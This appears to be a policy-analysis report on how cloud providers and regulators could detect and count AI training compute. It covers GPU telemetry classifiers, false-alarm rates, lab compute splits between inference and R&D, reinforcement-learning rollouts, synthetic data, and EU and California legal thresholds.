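No single signal is sufficient, so researchers train classifiers on combinations of readings. In an early result cited by Heim and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from a computing centre at MIT. Their classifiers distinguished ten model architectures, or neural network layouts, with about 95% accuracy. Knowing the layout doesn't tell a provider whether the customer is training the network or running it, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well a due diligence tier would work.

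Two experiments from 2026 are closer to what a provider needs. Rahman and Tajdari used Nvidia GPUs' built-in counters, which measure power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, among other things. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cable.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
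|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine counters, once a second | Electric current, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight GPUs in a server | One Nvidia H200 |
| Training | 867 runs | 510 recordings |
| Inference | 352 runs | 170 recordings |
| Other work | 185 runs | 250 recordings |
| Length of sample | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Task | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI |
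| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

Both teams used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. From each 30-second sample, Rahman and Tajdari computed 166 features, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. Their classifier recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. When they left out each type of GPU in turn and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was always at least 99%. Accuracy on unfamiliar workloads averaged 97.6%. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised almost half of their training runs. The classifier caught most disguises that were absent from its training data, but it missed more than half of the samples with the hardest one.

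Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and tested their classifier on models it had not been trained on. They found that training is most recognisable when the program updates the weights, a step that inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw drops briefly and has a different frequency pattern.

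These are good results, but a cloud provider can't assume it would match them. Rahman and Tajdari used only one server at a time, and they name services with many simultaneous users, which many of the largest inference customers run, as a gap in their data. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only while models were reading prompts, not while they were writing answers. They also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. If a frontier run updates its weights every 6.2 seconds, a five-second recording will sometimes miss the update, so the provider would need longer recordings.

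The evidence on simulation is even thinner. Rahman and Tajdari's other work includes 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulations of bodies attracting each other, along with cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Gargiulo and Kulp used short, repetitive calculations, such as sorting, and no complete scientific programs. Only ten of their recordings are of 8-bit matrix multiplication, the operation that an emulated simulation would use most. The classifier made about 30 errors in 930 recordings, so it could have got all ten wrong and still been 97% accurate.

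The two kinds of readings suit different rentals. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the system that reports the counters, which is reasonable if the provider runs its own software beneath the customer's. On a bare-metal server, the customer could falsify the readings, so the provider would need GPUs with tamper-resistant counters. Saleh K. (2026) also observes, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, that current GPUs offer few readings an outsider can trust. He explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate whether a GPU is busy even when its owner is untrustworthy.

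A probe on the power cable avoids the problem, because the provider owns the server and can fit the probe itself. It wouldn't have to equip every GPU. Suppose the provider has fitted probes to 20 of a customer's servers, chosen at random, and the customer trains on a fifth of its servers. The chance that all 20 probes miss the training is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, if the classifier makes no mistakes.

### How many flags would be wrong

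When few customers are training large models, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose 2,000 customers pass a volume threshold and 40 of them are training large models. A classifier that classifies 95% of each group correctly would flag 38 of those 40, along with 98 of the other 1,960. Only 38 of the 136 flags, or 28%, would be correct.

Lower error rates help less than one might expect. The table takes the rates from the two studies that report false alarms separately and applies them to the same 2,000 customers.

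| Error rates | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on each group | 38 | 98 | 28% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | 38 | 20 | 66% |

If a flag from the classifier automatically raises a customer's tier, the provider in the invented example would put 98 harmless customers through the heaviest checks to find 38 that are training. Each harmless customer would have to prove that the classifier was wrong, and the provider might already have reported that customer to the government. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for this reason.

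If a flag only prompts a question, the same classifier is useful. The provider has to contact 136 customers instead of 2,000, and most of the 98 flagged by mistake can explain themselves in an email or a meeting. The classifier misses two customers who are training, but the provider could reduce that number by accepting more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so a provider can choose a low cut-off for asking questions and a much higher one for anything with serious consequences.

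Flags are even less reliable if customers have already declared what they are doing. Suppose 30 of the 40 customers who are training declare it. The provider then needs the classifier only for the other 1,970, ten of whom are training without saying so. It would flag nine or ten of those ten and the same 98 customers who are not training, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Under a two-step count, a flag that contradicts a customer's declaration therefore justifies looking further but does not prove that the customer lied.

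A provider can avoid some errors by observing for longer before it acts. Ninety days contain 259,200 periods of 30 seconds, and at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate, about 7,900 of them would produce a false alarm on a GPU that never trained anything. A provider that acted on the first alarm would eventually flag everyone. It could instead wait until most of a day's samples look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tried a more formal version, which combines evidence from successive five-minute samples and is designed to keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1%, however long the provider watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms.

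More readings help only if the errors are more or less random. If a weather program always has the same rhythm as a training run, another month of readings will only make the provider more confident in the wrong answer. Kimpson and colleagues had so few false alarms because they drew their harmless days from the same model of inference they had used to set the detector's threshold. A real provider would have to set its threshold using the workloads its customers actually run.

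The classifier's definition of training also matters. Rahman and Tajdari's training class includes small jobs, such as teaching a network to sort pictures into ten categories. By that definition, far more than 40 of the 2,000 customers would probably be training something, since chatbot companies fine-tune their models and weather institutes now train their own. Most flags would then be correct but would be little help in identifying who is building a frontier model. The provider would have to combine the classifier's results with the amount of computing used.

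Classification errors matter less in that calculation. If a customer uses 86.4 million GPU-hours for inference alone and the classifier mislabels 3% of them, the provider will attribute 2.6 million hours to training. That is far below the 70 million hours that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes at 40% utilisation. This again assumes that the classifier does not consistently mislabel that customer's workload.

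### A process with declarations and follow-up

Heim and colleagues do not expect a provider to rely on a classifier alone. They sketch a process in four stages:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It records technical data from known workloads on each configuration. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
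3. It sets thresholds, or trains a classifier, and tests them on those recordings.
4. When a customer uses or requests one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then checks the answer with the automated classifier and investigates further where useful, especially if the classifier is unsure.

This is close to a two-step count, because the provider chooses which customers to ask based on the size and type of the rental. It also uses the classifier to decide where a person should look more closely, which is the use the arithmetic supports.

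Recording known workloads on large clusters is the expensive part. At $2 per GPU-hour, a provider that reserves 10,000 GPUs for one day to record a training run gives up $480,000 in rent. It could avoid most of that loss by recording consenting customers who declare that they are training. Their runs would show what ordinary training looks like on that hardware. The provider would also need recordings of ordinary inference and several kinds of simulation, and it might have few simulation customers to record.

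Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make the follow-up more precise. An inspector reviews a program's code once to confirm that the activity is permitted, while instruments record its power draw and network traffic. After that, the inspector checks only the readings and returns to the code if they depart from the recorded pattern. A cloud provider could offer this to a weather institute whose program keeps triggering alarms. The institute would let the provider review the code for an afternoon, and the provider would ask again only if the readings changed.

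Each new type of workload needs a new recording, so the method suits a customer who runs one program for years better than a company that changes its chatbot every month. Readings may also vary for the same program. Scher and Thiergart do not know, for example, whether the same model produces similar readings on 16 chips and on 128. If the readings vary a lot, the provider has to accept a wide range, and readings from other programs may fall within it.

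### What monitoring can reveal about customers

Cloud contracts generally let a provider look at a customer's data only if the customer agrees, the law requires it, or the provider needs to do so to keep the system working. Heim and colleagues therefore reject any scheme in which providers routinely read customers' code. They accept the use of technical readings but want the terms of service to state clearly how providers gather, store and use them. A customer who agreed to power monitoring for maintenance may not have agreed to its use for regulation.

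The readings may also be sensitive. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as independent of content, because power and temperature readings taken once a second do not reveal a model's weights or training data. Much finer measurements can reveal such information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model distributes work among its parts. An AI company that rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google would worry about this, because all three develop their own models.

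A provider could limit the privacy risk by collecting less data. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The provider could also classify each recording on the spot and keep only the result. The slower readings may still leak secrets, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Counting total GPU-hours requires none of these measurements, so any gain in classification comes with some loss of privacy.

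Customers might prefer to accept a technical limit. Scher and Thiergart give their high rating to restricting traffic between servers, not just monitoring it. They would arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text easily, but not gradients. Under one illustrative limit, they calculate that training across groups would process about 1,250 tokens a second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Meta's Llama run, even after a hundredfold allowance for compression and similar techniques.

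A chatbot company could choose servers connected in this way in exchange for a lower tier. The provider would know from its own network that the company was not training a frontier model, without needing a classifier or access to the company's code. A single group of 128 H100s could still train a model, but in 90 days at 40% utilisation it would perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4% of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. To use all its chips for one training run, the company would have to ask the provider to change the network, and the provider could repeat its checks then.

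The arrangement would not help everyone. Services that generate images or video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows. A large simulation needs fast connections for the same reason that training does, so the weather institute would still have to explain its workload. Slow connections also do not prevent a customer from using one model to produce training data for another. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if producing such data came to make up most of the cost of training, a limit on traffic between groups might not slow training much.

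## How much AI compute now goes to inference and reinforcement learning

As developers use a larger share of their compute to generate text and a smaller share to update weights, a training-only count covers less of the total. No large developer publishes a full breakdown of how it uses its chips. The best evidence is financial, and it usually separates only the cost of serving customers, which is inference, from the cost of research and development (R&D). The R&D figure combines training with experiments, synthetic data (training data that a model writes) and the developer's own use of its models.

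### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The most detailed breakdown, and one of the oldest, is Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its cloud spending in 2024. It relies on figures that OpenAI gave investors that September and that journalists later reported. Those figures included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D.

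Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it estimated the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so the estimate is rough. Denain and Wu (2026) put the total for all the released models at about $500 million in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That is about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and 7% of its total compute spending. Serving users took 26% of the total, and the remaining two-thirds went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

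Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of those costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Still, the three companies differ greatly in size and business, and final runs were well under half of R&D spending at all of them.

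### Later figures

The table gives the best available splits between R&D and serving users. All of them measure money.

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving users | Serving share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Estimated from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% | Leaked audited accounts |
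| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Estimated from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% | Serving cost and total disclosed, R&D estimated |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Disclosed |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Disclosed |

Epoch AI compiled the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai and the 2025 figures for Anthropic. It calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from second-hand reports that leave the exact accounting method uncertain.

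Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for that year, and Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing. Together, these figures would leave about 45% of the bill for inference, which is consistent with the estimate.

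OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a lower share for inference. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D, $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue" (the cost of delivering its products), and $527 million for sales and marketing. The sales and marketing payments could include compute for free ChatGPT users, but even if they were entirely for that, inference would account for only 38% of the payments. Zitron believes the R&D payments were most likely for training, though the accounts don't establish this. OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, and may have divided their use between training and inference differently.

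Neither estimate seems to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI divided its fleet evenly between inference and other work, adding Microsoft's chips would raise the share of inference from 50% to 60%.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports the newest breakdown of compute spending, taken from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of the total, compared with 44% a year earlier. That spending more than doubled, but R&D costs grew about fivefold. These figures contradict the common assumption that inference takes a steadily growing share of a developer's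 compute.

The 27% understates total inference, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which would bring the share of serving to about 34%. The R&D category also includes an undisclosed amount of computing for Anthropic's own use of Claude. And 27% may not be the share Anthropic would have chosen, since it reported that demand exceeded the compute it had. The split may already have changed. According to the investor-research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half, and $5 billion of this paid for expensive short-term capacity. Sacra's figures don't separate serving from research.

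Inference inside AI labs seems to be growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Running these agents doesn't change any model's weights, but the cost would probably appear under R&D.

Spending is also a poor guide to the number of operations performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips often sit idle during research, such as between experiments or while someone fixes a bug, so a dollar spent on research can buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run. Serving users also reduces the number of operations a dollar buys. If a developer spends equally on serving and R&D, and its chips reach 10% utilisation in serving and 30% in R&D, serving will account for only a quarter of its operations. A tier stated in FLOP would therefore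 give inference less weight than its share of the developer's cloud bill.

None of these splits describes AI computing as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, measured in chips, at the end of 2025. The rest includes compute for recommender systems, smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models. A company that only hosts other developers' models may do no training.

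### The growth of reinforcement learning

Nobody has published the share of a leading laboratory's compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales "thin". There is some evidence on how its compute use compares with that of pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

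Reinforcement learning added little to training compute at first. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2024 assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later disclosed that reinforcement learning and related steps for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 5% of the approximately 2.8 million used for the base model.

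Developers could therefore increase reinforcement learning compute many times over before it made up most of the total, and some have. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than pre-training the base model took. The article concludes that this is now true of frontier laboratories in general, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

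Reinforcement learning compute can matter even when it is smaller than pre-training compute. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through reinforcement learning and other post-training. If this is right, a regulator who counted only pre-training would have seen no new run behind any of those releases. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments.

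### The arithmetic of a reinforcement-learning step

In each reinforcement-learning step, a model generates answers (rollouts), a program scores them, and the training software updates the model's weights. In a common method, the software compares each score with the average for the same problem. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and four of sixteen are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software then changes the weights to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and copies the new weights to the servers that generate answers for the next step.

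How much of this work is inference? Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its *N* parameters for every token, and suppose it trains once on each token it generates. By the rules of thumb for inference and training:

generation: 2*N* FLOP per token

update: 6*N* FLOP per token

share of generation: 2*N* / (2*N* + 6*N*) = 25%

Rollouts take a larger share of chip time than of computation, because generation uses chips less efficiently. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when updating, the times are proportional to 2 / 0.10 = 20 and 6 / 0.40 = 15. Rollouts then take 20 / 35, or about 57%, of the GPU-hours. A provider looking at the bill would attribute most of this training run to servers running a model without changing it.

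Utilisation is low partly because answers differ in length. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen answers take 4,000 tokens each and the last takes 30,000. If the system waits for the longest answer before continuing, it produces 90,000 tokens, which is 19% of the 480,000 that the sixteen places on the chips could have produced in that time. Developers can fill the gaps by starting on other problems, but then some answers will come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Agents can make the waiting worse. For example, an agent that repairs software has to run the program's tests before it can write its next line, and the tests may not need an accelerator.

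The 10% utilisation figure for generation may be too high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning overall, and their appendix gives an even lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. The worked example averages 23% over the whole cycle. If updates still run at 40%, rollouts would take 63% of GPU time at an average utilisation of 20%, 81% at 10% and 91% at 5%. Denain and Wu assumed these ranges rather than measuring them, but the developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source program for this kind of training, also report that generation takes most of the running time, about 80%.

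The other assumption, that the model trains once on every token, is often wrong too. If all sixteen answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers can also reuse answers, or have a second model score them. The table keeps the utilisation rates of 10% and 40%. It applies the 40% rate to a model that reads and scores answers, because reading is about as efficient as training.

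| Variation | Inference share of operations | Inference share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer used once | 25% | 57% |
| Half of the answers discarded | 40% | 73% |
| Each answer used for four updates | 8% | 25% |
| A model of the same size scores every answer | 40% | 63% |

The proportion therefore varies considerably between developers, and a regulator couldn't set a single conversion rate from updates to rollouts. In most of these cases, though, rollouts account for the majority of the GPU-hours but less than half of the operations, so they would weigh more in a tier measured in GPU-hours than in one measured in operations.

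### Rollouts at a second provider

The servers that generate rollouts don't need to be in the same building as the servers that update the weights. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using rollouts generated on contributors' computers around the world. A developer could similarly generate rollouts with one cloud provider and update the weights with another.

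Suppose one provider's H100s update the weights for 90 days while the other's generate the rollouts, at the utilisation rates above.

| | First provider: updates | Second provider: rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 26,000 | 34,700 |
| GPU-hours | 56 million | 75 million |
| Operations | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Do the weights change there? | Yes | No |

The whole run takes about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither provider sees a training run above 10²⁶. The first sees a somewhat smaller training run, and the second sees only a large GPU fleet running inference, so a training-only count would put the second provider's customer at zero. If the providers instead counted all GPU-hours and the tier began at 70 million, the second provider would have to check the customer and the first would not, even though the model's weights change only on the first provider's hardware.

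The second provider might notice unusual network traffic. A normal chatbot may keep the same weights for weeks. If the developer sends new weights for a 100-billion-parameter model every ten minutes, the servers will receive 200 gigabytes each time, an average of about 333 megabytes a second. The answers leaving the servers would amount to only about 69 megabytes a second. But the developer could send updates less often, or send only the changes to the weights, which may compress well. A provider that recognised the pattern would also need to know that another company was doing the updates. Even a perfect classifier would correctly label these servers as running inference.

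Under a two-step count, the second provider could treat the rollouts as training if the developer answered honestly about the outputs. But it couldn't add them to the first provider's total unless the two shared information, so the developer would have to declare the size of the whole run to both.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data raises the same problem at an earlier stage. A developer may use one model, without changing its weights, to write textbook passages, worked solutions or computer programs, and later train another model on them.

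The compute needed to generate training data depends on the size of the model that generates it. If that model is the same size as the one being trained, generation again takes 25% of the operations. If it has ten times as many parameters, generating a token takes 20*N* FLOP and training on it takes 6*N*, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model being trained. Generation then takes 77% of the operations and, at the same utilisation rates as before, 93% of the GPU time. Developing a small model can therefore involve a large amount of inference that is missed if only the compute for weight updates is counted.

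The absolute amounts can still be modest. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European Union's threshold. At 10% utilisation, 2,600 H100s could do this in 90 days. The provider would see a customer running a model around the clock with few user queries, which looks much like a company processing an archive.

No developer has disclosed how much of its compute goes to generating synthetic data. Denain and Wu include this work in R&D but don't estimate its share. As part of a scenario, the *Compute Forecast* by AI 2027 projects that by 2027 the leading laboratory will use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data and 35% for experiments.

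A developer can also get synthetic data from someone else's model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The computation for those answers would have run on chips that Anthropic owned or rented, so MiniMax's cloud provider had no way to count it. The amount of computation was probably small. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the total would be about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05% of the European threshold. Adding this to the count would hardly affect the customer's tier, even though answers from a much better model can be more useful to a developer than the number of operations suggests.

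### What the law counts as training

Lawmakers have begun to cover these activities by defining training as more than weight updates. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory text, training compute includes all computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take the same approach and also cover reinforcement learning.

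On this definition, rollouts and synthetic data generation count because their purpose is to improve the model. The recital refers to generating the data, so answers that the developer discards would seem to count too. Serving users does not count, since it happens after deployment and doesn't change the model. If a developer later trains on its users' conversations, it is unclear whether the inference that produced them should count, since the developer would have run it anyway.

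Experiments are harder to classify. A small test run may help a developer choose a design for the final model, but none of the test model's weights are used in that model. If "activities intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" included every such test, a developer would have to decide how to divide years of research among several models. A narrower reading would leave out most of what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024.

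California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European recital, the law doesn't mention synthetic data. Rollouts probably count because they are part of reinforcement learning, though the law doesn't mention them separately.

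These differences matter for a model near the threshold. Consider an invented model with the following history:

| Computation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |
| Synthetic data | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |

The model stays below 10²⁶ operations if only weight updates count, but exceeds that threshold if rollouts count too, with or without the synthetic data. The European threshold is ten times lower, so the model would exceed it partway through pre-training.

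A cloud provider would also have trouble with customers who improve an existing model. SB 53 appears to add a developer's modifications to the computation behind the model it started from. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and applies 5 × 10²⁴ more in reinforcement learning. The total is about 1.03 × 10²⁶, but the company's cloud provider has seen only about 5% of it. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European approach would be easier to use for a due diligence tier in one respect, because the cloud provider can see the added computation on its own machines. But the cloud provider would still need to know how much compute the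 original model took.

Both laws require AI developers, who know which outputs they trained on and which they sent to users, to do the counting. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A cloud provider that had to apply the same definitions would know less than the developer and would depend on the developer's answers.

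### What a training-only count leaves out

A narrow definition counts only the weight updates of the final training run. The whole cost of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 was about $500 million of the $6.8 billion it spent on compute, so this definition would have missed at least 93% of that spending. In the worked example of reinforcement learning, it would also miss 57% of the run's GPU-hours and 25% of its operations. Much of the computation missed at OpenAI, such as the experiments that showed which designs to use, made its models better.

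If the narrow definition covers every job that changes weights, including experiments, it misses less compute. No published figures separate these jobs from other R&D, so the difference can't be calculated. Rollouts and synthetic data generation would still not count, and both probably use more chip time than in 2024.

A broad definition on the European model includes them. It would have covered between 7% of OpenAI's 2024 spending, if almost none of the other R&D counted, and 74%, if all of it did. It would still have left out the 26% spent on serving users. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, even counting all research would have missed between about a quarter and a third of the compute, depending on how much of the total went to free users. The missing part includes the compute that customers use to run large groups of agents on finished models, and the risks from those agents are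 the main reason for counting inference. Both definitions would count no compute for a company that only serves an open-weight model.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart aimed their verification scheme at pre-training and warned that governments might later have to target inference or post-training. The broad definition of training covers some of this compute, and it describes what goes into a capable model better than the narrow one does. But the rollouts and synthetic data generation it adds run on the hardware as inference, so a provider of raw servers can count them as training only if the customer says what the outputs are for.

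## How many harmless customers a total count catches

A total count includes compute used for rollouts and synthetic data, which a training-only count can miss, but it also catches customers who train nothing. How many of these customers it catches depends on the threshold and on who else rents accelerators in large numbers. Providers publish little about who rents at that scale.

### Five customers with the same bill

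Five hypothetical customers each rent 1,000 H100s for 90 days. One pretrains a language model, one improves a model by reinforcement learning, one serves a chatbot, one runs weather simulations and one runs the recommender for an online shop. Each uses 2.16 million GPU-hours on chips with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, each gets the same $4.3 million bill.

The table shows how many million GPU-hours would count under each rule. The narrow training-only count covers weight updates, and the broad one adds rollouts and synthetic data. The two-step column assumes that the provider questions anyone with more than 750 chips, that all five customers answer honestly and that only those who train go into the high tier. The last column applies the US remote access rule of November 2026 as if each customer were a Chinese company renting from a data centre outside the United States.

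| Customer | Narrow training-only | Broad training-only | Total | Two-step result | Export licence if Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | High tier | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 2.16 | 2.16 | High tier | Yes |
| Chatbot | 0 | 0 | 2.16 | Low tier | Yes |
| Weather simulation | 0 | 0 | 2.16 | Low tier | Yes |
| Shop recommender | 0 | 0 | 2.16 | Low tier | No, if the exporter reports it |

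The 0.93 million figure is based on rollouts taking 57% of the second customer's chip time. The retailer's zeros depend on the assumption that it only runs a finished recommender. If it spent a tenth of its time retraining the system on recent purchases, both training-only counts would be 0.22 million hours, so these counts can include harmless work too.

With a threshold of 750 chips, a total count puts all five customers in the same tier. How many of them are there by mistake depends on what the regulator wants to find:

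- If it wants to find anyone who trains models, three of the five are mistakes.
- If it wants to find frontier developers, all five are. At 40% utilisation, the first customer performs about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. It would need eight years to reach 10²⁶.
- If it wants to find large groups of AI agents, the chatbot company deserves the most attention, because its servers could run about 5,500 of them.

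The example has one customer of each kind, so these proportions are not estimates for the real market. They do show that a threshold of about a thousand chips is a poor way to find frontier developers, whichever workloads are counted.

### Why a training threshold can't simply be reused

A legislature could avoid choosing a new number by borrowing one from a law about training. But suppose a chatbot service generates a trillion tokens a day using a dense model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, it performs

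2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP per day.

It passes 10²⁵ operations after about 71 days and 10²⁶ after just under two years, without training anything.

Training the model might have taken fewer operations than the lower figure, which is the threshold in the AI Act. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that ran the model would still exceed the threshold number of operations in ten weeks.

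The result is worse if the provider counts GPU-hours. At the 40% utilisation of a training run, 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 7 million H100-hours. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day at 10% utilisation needs about 16,400 H100s, which use 7 million GPU-hours in 18 days. The provider would therefore move the company up a tier on day 18, when it had performed only a quarter of the threshold's 10²⁵ operations.

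Counting only the last 90 days stops old use from accumulating, but this service would still exceed the lower threshold because it performs 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations in any 90 days. A service would have to generate about 8 trillion tokens a day to exceed the higher threshold. Most chatbot companies would stay below that, but so would a developer who spreads a training run of 10²⁶ operations over a year. To choose a sensible threshold for total use, a regulator would need to know how much computing ordinary customers rent.

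### Who rents large clusters

Cloud providers could work out from their invoices how many customers have more than 1,000 accelerators, but they don't usually publish such counts, let alone by industry. Egan and Heim expect that few customers would come near a frontier threshold, but that is little help in estimating how many companies rent a thirtieth as much.

The supply of rented chips limits how many harmless customers a total count could catch. Suppose that providers rent out 5 million H100s and that five AI companies have 4 million of them. The remaining million could supply at most 1,000 customers with 1,000 chips each, and fewer in practice, since many customers rent smaller amounts. These figures are invented, but a regulator could get real ones by asking providers only for the number of accounts above several possible thresholds, without names.

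There is little evidence about particular industries. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) names gaming, education and agriculture as users of the older, less advanced chips that the rule also covered. It says these industries have "no nexus to national security" but gives no figures. An agricultural company that uses twenty GPUs to analyse photographs of crops would be far below a tier of 1,000. The comments are therefore evidence that many kinds of business use accelerators, but they don't establish that many of these businesses rent large clusters.

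Scientific users may also be rarer among cloud customers than the weather institute in the example suggests. The British Met Office runs its forecasts on a supercomputer operated by Microsoft, but that machine uses ordinary processors and would add nothing to a count of accelerators. Film studios and banks do use accelerators, but how often they rent a thousand at once is not public.

The evidence is better for companies that run AI models. Large developers spend billions of dollars a year on serving users. Epoch AI estimates that frontier laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves more than half for others, including smaller developers, recommendation systems and companies that host open-weight models. Much of that computing happens in companies' own data centres, but some is rented. Most of the harmless customers above a threshold of 1,000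 chips are therefore probably AI companies serving finished models. If so, an exemption for science would help fewer customers than its prominence in the debate suggests.

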